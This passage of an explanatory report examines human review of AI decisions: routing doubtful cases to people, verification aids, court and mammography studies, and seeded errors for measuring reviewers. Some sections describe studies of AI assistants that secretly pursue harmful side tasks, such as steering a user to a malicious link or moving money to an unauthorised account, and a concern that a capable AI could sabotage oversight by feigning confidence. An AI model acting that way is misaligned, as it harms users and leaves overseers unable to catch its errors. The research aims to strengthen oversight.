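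Every form of assistance made raters slower, so the quotations improved accuracy but not speed. The time saved came from sending people only 15% of the sentences.

### How much of the gain was practice?

The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining routing with the quotations. Jain and colleagues repeated that condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, while their majority vote was right on 84.5%. The 91.3% therefore depends heavily on having several people judge the same sentence, and a moderation team with one reviewer per post could not expect to match it.

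Some of the two-point difference may be due to practice, because many of these raters had also taken part in the earlier experiments, whereas the 89.3% for routing without assistance came from the first round. A later round supports this. Unaided raters had improved by then, and routing to them gave 90.3%. Routing to raters with the quotations gave 90.5%, which was no real improvement.

In that round, showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that does little for a beginner can evidently make a more skilled reviewer less accurate, so a company that tests an assistant on new staff would have to test it again a few months later.

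### When the doubtful cases are hard for everyone

Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The 1,586 items included science questions, logic puzzles, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 400 paid participants, none of them recruited as subject experts, answered the same items without assistance.

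The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the weakness in the Google DeepMind study. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of those 952 items, and the best routing rule was right on 69.3%. The difference is about four items, far too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have raised accuracy by less than nine points over the AI alone. The actual routing achieved about a twentieth of that gain. The AI's confidence was often similar whether it was right or wrong, and the routing rules left between 93% and 99% of items to the AI.

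The other condition failed too. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while individuals without assistance were right 28.4% of the time. An AI can be unsure because it lacks something people know, but it can also be unsure because the question is hard for everyone, and sending a difficult chemistry problem to someone who knows no chemistry doesn't help.

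Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy on these items to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. This mostly helped where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The ten-point gain also shrinks to about three points if the majority vote of three people replaces individual answers.

But people and the AI made different mistakes. A perfect method of choosing between the AI's answer and an assisted person's would have reached 53% accuracy on these items. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to do something unsafe. People caught cases the AI missed, such as a conversation that gradually led the user to find a researcher's email address, and the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by type of threat, which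 could work better than routing by confidence, but they base this on only a small number of such disagreements.

### A rule for when to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) works out which cases the AI should decide and which should go to people. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it says "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below it. Its chance of being right is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, written max{x, 1 − x}. This is 90% at x = 0.9, 80% at x = 0.2, and 50% at x = 0.5.

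V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x gives the right verdict. The AI alone is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. If V(x) is lower than that, involving a person reduces accuracy, so the AI should decide alone. If V(x) is higher, the statement should go to a person.

Someone who used the AI's figure perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Automation therefore improves accuracy only because people overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

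To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia and mostly true. Participants saw the probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search online themselves. They spent about 47 seconds on each statement. When the AI was completely unsure, at x = 0.5, they were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when it was more than about two-thirds sure either way, with x below 0.33 or above 0.69.

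The researchers used this curve to predict how well other ways of dividing the work would do, then tested those methods with 2,000 new people. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The table also includes the AI working alone, which needed no participants.

| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's figure | 72.3% |
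| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% |
| The AI where confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |

Both forms of routing beat the AI alone, so human review helped. But showing people the AI's figure on the doubtful statements made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same statement.

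### Too little effort or too much self-confidence?

People put in less effort when they could see the AI's figure. They used outside sources about 9% less often and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3. They cut back most where the AI was confident, which is a sensible way to save time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made people's independent judgement only 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI was confident were false.

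The larger problem was people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that perfect reasoning with the same information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence would have provided 1.7 of those points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have provided only 0.1.

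These people therefore relied on the AI too little, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. This may be because a probability alone is less persuasive than an argument with a conclusion. If so, a warning to be more sceptical would improve the judgments of people who read arguments but worsen those of people who see only probabilities.

Radiologists relied too little on the AI for a different reason. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about an earlier experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but its help did not change their average accuracy. The radiologists judged the quality of their own readings fairly well but gave the AI's readings too little weight. They also treated the AI's readings as independent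 of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Radiologists were more accurate with the AI's help when it was confident, but less accurate than with no help when it was uncertain. This is a problem for routing, which sends people the cases where the AI is uncertain. The fact-checking evidence suggests that withholding the AI's assessment in those cases would lose almost nothing. It would be safer to show relevant quotations or search results instead, at least to less practised reviewers.

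### What happens when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model when the participants did their work in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later calculated how the best division of labour would change if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. They combined the new model's probabilities with the V(x) they had already measured, without running another experiment with people.

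Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best mixed design would send 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. With GPT-4o, the best design sent 45.5% to people and raised accuracy by over two percentage points. People still have a role with Sol, but they are barely better than the AI on most of the statements they would get.

Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139, which would remove a net three or four errors. At about 45 seconds each, that would take less than two hours. It could be worth doing for claims about medicine, but probably not for trivia. If people instead decided all 1,000 while seeing Sol's figure, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, adding about 34 errors.

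These figures depend on V(x) staying the same, and it could change in either direction. The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. Experts with more time would probably beat the AI over a wider range. But a statement Sol is unsure of may be much harder than one GPT-4o was unsure of, as with the doubtful items in Xu and colleagues' study. People might then be less accurate on such statements than the old curve predicts, and the small gain could disappear.

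Sol's true error rate is also uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol may therefore be considerably more accurate than 86.4%, which would leave even fewer errors for people to correct.

### Confident errors reach nobody

Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure of leaves its confident mistakes unchecked. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI fact-checker made about 236 errors in 1,918 sentences. About 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125, more than half, were in sentences that nobody checked. Even if the raters had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy could not have risen above 93.5%. The best arrangement reached 91.3%, and confident mistakes by the AI made up about three-quarters of its remaining errors.

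A low average error rate among confident verdicts can also hide a type of case on which the AI is regularly wrong. Xu and colleagues found this on the tasks most relevant to supervising AI. GPT-5-mini had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in each of 306 transcripts. When a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one, the correct verdict had the higher confidence score in about 80% of pairs on the general questions, but in about 50% on the transcripts, which is no better than chance.

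The worst results came from transcripts in which an assistant might have been pursuing a harmful secret task alongside its official one. GPT-5-mini was highly confident on these but wrong about 40% of the time. Recalibration could lower its confidence to match this error rate, but reviewers still couldn't tell from the scores which verdicts were wrong. Sending these transcripts to people wouldn't have solved the problem either, because their majority vote was right less often than the AI was.

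The same study also tested routing parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered those for which its confidence was at least 80%, and passed the rest to people. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions on subjects such as weeds and ground cover, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments, and answered them all itself. This method gave the wrong final verdict on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. The mistake was in the choice of questions, so each answer about the spreadsheet could have been correct and deserved its high confidence.

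A system depends less on what the AI notices if unflagged cases still get ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the food-assistance simulation described earlier, also tested an AI that missed some of the errors it could in principle detect. With that AI, four fewer jurisdictions reached the target when people reviewed only flagged cases, and two fewer when they also reviewed unflagged ones.

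Another approach is to choose a limit for the share of the AI's errors that nobody audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods that stay below such a limit while auditing as few decisions as possible. In Jain and colleagues' study, that share was 53%. A company that wanted it below 10% would have to send people many more sentences, including some the AI was fairly sure of. The savings depend on how well the AI's confidence scores predict its errors. If the scores are no better than chance, as on the deception transcripts, the company would have to audit about 90% of decisions to catch 90% of the errors.

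### Should the AI make most decisions alone?

The case for removing people from most decisions is strong where the AI is much more accurate than the available reviewers. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues left to the AI, it was right about 92% of the time, while the overall figures imply that the raters' majority vote was right about 82% of the time. Letting raters overrule the AI on those sentences would have more than doubled the errors. Requiring a human to decide every case in that setting would make decisions worse and more expensive.

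The same figures limit how a company can use checks on confident verdicts. If a reviewer of that quality disagrees with a confident AI, the reviewer is probably wrong. The disagreement should send the case to someone with more time or expertise, rather than automatically reverse the verdict.

Checking some of the confident verdicts is still useful, partly because the company needs those checks to keep the routing accurate. Calibration requires items with known answers at every level of confidence, and if people judge only the doubtful items, the company stops getting fresh answers for the confident ones. Users may start asking about new subjects, or attackers may change their methods, until verdicts given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time. Reviewers who see only doubtful items would not notice this change, but a small random sample of confident verdicts could reveal it.

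Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved. The AI may have weaknesses that a model in training learns to exploit, and people are unlikely to share all of them. People also have to say what they value, particularly in new situations. And a capable AI might sabotage the judging of other systems. Confidence-based routing would be a poor defence against sabotage, because the AI could keep a false verdict from being checked by appearing sure of it.

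These reasons are stronger for some tasks than others. If an AI is checking encyclopaedia facts, an occasional confident mistake may be acceptable if decisions are better overall. If it is checking whether another AI is deceiving its users, its confidence is not yet a safe basis for deciding which cases people see. The company needs to choose those cases another way, such as by the type of action or the harm it could do.

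The thresholds in these studies treat all mistakes as equally bad, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose an AI gives a security alert a 3% chance of being a real attack. Calling such alerts harmless would be right 97% of the time. But if a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless investigation, the expected harm from closing the alert is about three times that from investigating it. The alert should go to a person, even though the AI is confident that it is harmless.

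That calculation assumes that the person would recognise the attack. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts who could see the AI's verdict missed 46% of the attacks the AI had wrongly cleared, so they caught 54%. At that rate, an investigation would still prevent about 1.6 times its cost in expected harm. If the catch rate fell below a third, the investigation would cost more than it saved.

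## When does assistance make review both faster and more accurate?

Sending a doubtful case to a person is worthwhile only if that person is likely to get it right. A study of court files and a large trial of breast screening both found that AI reduced the work and improved the results. The two projects used AI in different ways, and neither result applies to every kind of review.

### Finding the right page in a court file

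When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person never responds, the company can ask the court to rule in its favor by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. Researchers at Stanford audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

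*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an assistant built with the court's help. For each requirement, the assistant finds the pages most likely to matter and copies out relevant quotations and tables. Software then searches the original file for each quotation and discards any it can't find. The language model gives its verdict, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", only after this check, with a short reason and a link to the passage. To check the date of a debtor's last payment, for example, a reviewer can read one highlighted line instead of searching the file.

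The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 6.0% more accurate. The table converts the published rates into approximate counts for 204 case reviews in each group, with seven requirements per case.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
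|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 89) | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | 143 | 76 |
| Seconds per requirement | 49 | 37 |

Students missed defects less often and raised fewer false alarms, so they had become better at telling sound paperwork from defective, not just stricter or more lenient. They also found about 50% more defects per hour.

Accuracy alone would not show this, because a reviewer who approved everything unread would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the assisted students, and missed all 89 defects. The improvement in finding defects is less certain than the fall in wrongful rejections, because six of the eight extra defects found concerned a single requirement, that the sum requested match the original complaint.

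The researchers also counted cases of overreliance, in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. They found only a few cases per requirement, and assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Appropriate reliance, in which an assisted student accepted correct advice on a requirement that an unaided student had misjudged, affected accuracy more.

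There is much stronger evidence that the assistant improved the students' work than that the students improved on its recommendations. On its own, the assistant would have made about 104 errors in 1,428 decisions, while students using it made about 90. The researchers couldn't distinguish this reduction of about one error per hundred decisions from chance. If the students corrected just over half of the assistant's errors, they must also have overturned about 40 of its correct recommendations.

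Students gained most on questions that would otherwise have required searching through many pages. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt, 48% fewer on the debtor's address and 47% fewer on the date of last payment, and spent about 30% less time on each. On the debt's chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, they spent only 18% less time, and neither the time saved nor the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

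The assistant could be more or less useful to court staff than to these students. Staff often have months of experience, while the students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. At the average times in the table, unaided students spent nearly six minutes on the seven requirements and assisted students a little over four. The assistant therefore brought beginners roughly to the pace staff already work at, and the experiment can't show how much faster staff would become.

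The students and the court also tended to make different mistakes. Unaided students rejected too often. In one part of the audit, the court had rejected none of the 92 requests, although six had serious defects. Court staff therefore need help finding defects, while most of the students' gain came from fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest that the assistant might help the court find more defects than it helped students find, and they plan a year-long study there.

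### Replacing a second reader

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares this standard with AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial, which covered nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% that scored 10, and one radiologist read almost all the others. The trial measured the radiologists' work by the number of readings they did.

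Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. On examinations with higher scores, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first, and the researchers told radiologists to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This at least reduced the risk of anchoring on a particular spot.

The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the group without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. They called back a similar number of healthy women for further tests, 772 with AI and 765 without. Unlike many studies of AI assistance, the trial used real patients and confirmed cancers by examining tissue.

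Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next, or within two years of the last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

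Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. This gain is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because the interval rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings. Later screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early may still be valuable, though the trial has not yet shown whether it saves lives.

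MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can replace most second readings with AI without finding fewer cancers. It doesn't show that a single radiologist reads faster or better with AI, because no group had one radiologist reading each mammogram without AI. Hernström and colleagues counted readings but didn't measure how long they took, so radiologists could have spent longer on each one. A security team in which one analyst checks each alert has no second check to remove, so it can't expect to save 44% of its work by copying this design.

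The trial also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of which scans got two readers. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it wasn't. This could counter the tendency to miss rare targets. They report that earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used AI differently, found only 4% to 5% more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes using AI to give a third opinion that the two radiologists couldn't see. This approach worked better than ordinary double reading, but two people still read every scan.

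### The cost of checking

Assistance is most likely to make review both faster and more accurate when checking the AI's claim takes much less effort than doing the task from scratch. Suppose finding a date in a file takes five minutes, but reading the line the AI cites takes 20 seconds. A reviewer with one minute can't find the date unaided but has time to check the AI's answer. If checking also takes five minutes, the same reviewer can only trust the answer, ignore it or guess.

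Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may be why so many kinds of explanation have helped less than hoped. Evaluating the AI's reasoning can take as long as answering the original question, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

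The court study fits this principle because students gained most on facts that were tedious to find but easy to confirm. So does the earlier result that fact-checkers did better with quotations alone than without help. Recchia's participants, by contrast, had to learn some contract law before they could tell whether GPT-4 had applied the right rule, and 20 minutes of research didn't make them more accurate than the model.

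Citations make some errors much easier to catch than others. If the assistant misreads a date, the reviewer can see the mistake in the highlighted line. But if it correctly cites one statement of the balance and overlooks a different figure 30 pages later, the reviewer can confirm the citation and still reach the wrong verdict. Checking a claim that a document is missing can require reading the whole file. Mistakes like these are errors of omission, which training didn't reduce in Skitka's experiments. A designer could make them easier to catch by having the software list every balance or date in the file, including those that contradict the verdict.

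The marks on the Swedish mammograms were also quick to check, because a radiologist could look straight at the spot. Radiologists often disagreed with the AI. The researchers had told them to recall any woman whose examination the AI placed in its highest risk category, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. When the AI rated an examination low-risk, a radiologist still had to read the whole image.

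### One suggested answer or several arguments

Reviewers can skip even an easy check if the screen offers an answer they can accept without it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared two ways of presenting AI help to people reporting illegal content. In the study, 450 people living in Germany read an imitation social media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke.

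One group of 150 people had no AI help. Another 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. The remaining 150 saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with no suggested answer. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other. For the group that saw several arguments, wrong help meant that the AI argued most strongly for a wrong provision.

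| | One suggested provision | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw several arguments were far more likely to choose correctly. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision resembled the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. People rejected plainly irrelevant suggestions more often in either format. When the AI was right, people who saw several arguments were slower and possibly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

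This result complicates the principle about the effort of checking. The arguments gave people more to read, so checking should have taken more effort, yet people resisted more of the AI's errors. They may have done so because they had to compare the provisions before choosing, whereas people with a single suggestion could skip the comparison. Having the alternatives side by side may also have made the comparison easier, despite the extra reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

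Which design is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If all four accuracy figures are taken at face value, people shown several arguments would choose correctly more often than people shown a single suggestion if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the single suggestion would lead to 84.7% correct choices and the several arguments to 81.6%, and the single suggestion would probably be faster too. A platform with an accurate AI might still prefer the arguments if the rare errors did enough harm. These estimates assume that people would respond the same way to an AI with a different error rate, which the experiment didn't test.

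Better choices did not lead to better reports in other respects. Two coders rated the reasons people wrote for their decisions and found no reliable difference between the groups. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who had seen several arguments still chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who had seen one suggestion. That difference could have been due to chance, but it is not evidence that considering both sides made people more restrained.

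Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing several arguments only when the AI's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. That would save time on easy cases, but users who agree with one of the AI's confident mistakes would still see only a single suggestion.

### Making people think first

A more direct remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

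Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first, which they could then change. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The obstacles raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% for people without AI help.

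The obstacles did not improve overall accuracy. When people had AI help, they chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the obstacles and 56% without them, compared with 42% when they had no AI. These figures imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI had judged correctly, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals it had judged incorrectly.

People also found the systems with obstacles more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a review tool by asking reviewers which they like could therefore easily pick one that makes them miss errors. The obstacles mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. Only this group improved significantly on the whole task, including the substitute, when the AI was wrong.

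Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. All three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and lower performance. A reviewer who faces the same obstacle hundreds of times a day may also learn to click through it, as doctors do with repeated warnings.

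Another drawback of deciding before seeing the AI's answer is that the reviewer has to do the whole task first, so the AI provides a second opinion but saves no time on that item. An organisation can make up for this by saving work elsewhere. In the Swedish trial, radiologists examined each image before turning on the AI's marks, but the hospitals saved far more work by dropping most second readings. A security team could do something similar by having software gather the evidence and asking the analyst for a provisional verdict before showing the AI's. The team would still save time on searching, and the analyst would form a view of the case without the AI's influence.

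### When people and AI do better together

In the court study, people with AI were at least as accurate as either people or AI alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

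The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one study that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they were right on 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone.

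Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for human oversight of AI systems that outperform people. But someone who is worse than the AI at a task can still be able to check its answers. A law student may be worse than the assistant at finding a payment date in 55 pages and still see at once that the line it cites gives a different date. A weaker reviewer may therefore improve on the AI's work when its errors are easy to check, which would explain why the assisted students at least matched an assistant that was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement.

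*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. More capable models have not made the combination reliably better than its stronger member. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone.

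These averages don't show whether a particular review process should use AI, because they combine different tasks and measures of performance. Much of the gain over unaided people may also come from people agreeing with a more accurate AI. In the 2024 analysis, that gain averaged 0.74 when the AI alone performed better than people alone.

The two analyses had different results for explanations. In the first, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, while in the second, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. That may mean explanations have become more useful, or only that they persuade people to follow AI systems that are now usually right. Neither analysis separates explanations that are easy to check from those that aren't, so neither tests the principle suggested by the court study.

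In the newer analysis, results were also better where people and AI did different parts of a task, as when software finds the passages and a person judges them. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that studies with divided work may also differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same statements and the same AI throughout, and nearly all the gain in their experiment also came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

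## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are really checking?

A security team has to measure for itself whether its analysts caught the AI's errors last month. It can't learn this from published experiments, and most of the figures it already collects don't help.

### What the usual figures miss

Suppose an analyst starts approving every AI verdict without reading the alert. The number of alerts closed goes up, the average time to resolution goes down, and agreement with the AI reaches 100%. A manager could take all three as good news. The agreement rate is especially hard to interpret because it also rises when the AI gets better.

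Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much either, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were usually confident when they had missed a hidden mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check an AI agent's work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so a company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the new screen a success.

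*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control but weaken the reality. It suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. An organisation can judge the quality of an override only if it knows whether the AI was right, and one way to know is to plant the errors itself.

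### Projected threats at airports

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real items to measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes. The longest-running example comes from airports, where the method is called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the picture; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The software records whether the screener found each inserted threat. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

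Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the projections had almost 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%. A smaller comparison by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017 found a modest link in one set of data and none in another, so the airport study is the best evidence so far that seeded errors measure a real ability.

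The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, and their scores rose over the four years to around 90%. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the pictures. The airport used two libraries, each with about 1,000 pictures of only about 250 objects shown from four angles, and the average screener saw 345 projections every six months.

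Seeded errors can also show when attention fails. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of projection data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, a drop that a count of bags screened would not have revealed.

The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so they weren't reviewing a machine's verdict. To adapt the method to AI-assisted review, an organisation would take an item with a known answer and attach a wrong verdict with a plausible reason, as Bono did in the phishing trial. Software would have to withdraw the item after the reviewer's decision, so that an invented break-in didn't set off a real response, and keep it out of any case history that the AI consults.

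The organisation should also include verdicts it knows are correct, because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every seeded error. The airport's system inserted only threats, so Buser and colleagues could measure hits but not false alarms. Systems that insert pictures of whole bags can measure both, since some of the bags can be harmless.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The margin of about 13 percentage points is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors.

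Auditing real items at random gives a much less precise answer for the same effort, because most of the items contain no error. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an audit of 400 items will find about 20 errors, so a measured catch rate of 70% would be uncertain by about 20 points. The table shows how quickly the work grows.

| Wrong verdicts in the sample | Margin around a 70% catch rate | Items to audit if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | Items to audit if the AI is wrong 1% of the time |
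|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | ±13 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 323 | ±5 points | about 6,500 | about 32,000 |

These margins apply to a single estimate, and detecting a change takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, a team would need about 350 seeded errors before the fall and another 350 after it.

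Judging individuals is harder still. Fifty seeded errors shared among ten analysts may give a rough picture of the team, but an organisation can learn almost nothing about any one analyst from five. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, adequate for a first indication. The recommended minimum is 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that took 159 projections per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six, when more screeners had scores near the top. By then, about four in five screeners hadn't seen that many. A dozen seeded errors would therefore be too few to justify disciplining a reviewer, because differences in scores would mostly be due to chance.

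### How seeding changes the work

Seeding makes errors more common than they are in real work. In a shift of 200 alerts with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, adding six seeded errors (about the airport's rate) raises the share of wrong verdicts from 5% to about 8%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the share rises from 1% to about 4%. Since people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, reviewers may do better with seeding than without it.

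*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this in the laboratory. In one experiment, 50 students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L, and one display in ten contained a T. In another block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. This raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the extra displays worked by making Ts seem more common, and not through the feedback alone.

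Seeding can therefore improve review as well as measure it, provided the organisation keeps seeding errors. If a company seeds errors for a two-week trial and then stops, the catch rate during the trial will probably be higher than in the weeks that follow.

The improvement was also narrow. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that they were drawn more to shapes resembling the frequent target, but didn't examine more shapes overall. If a security team plants only mislabelled phishing emails, its analysts may get better at catching those and score well, yet overlook stolen passwords as often as before.

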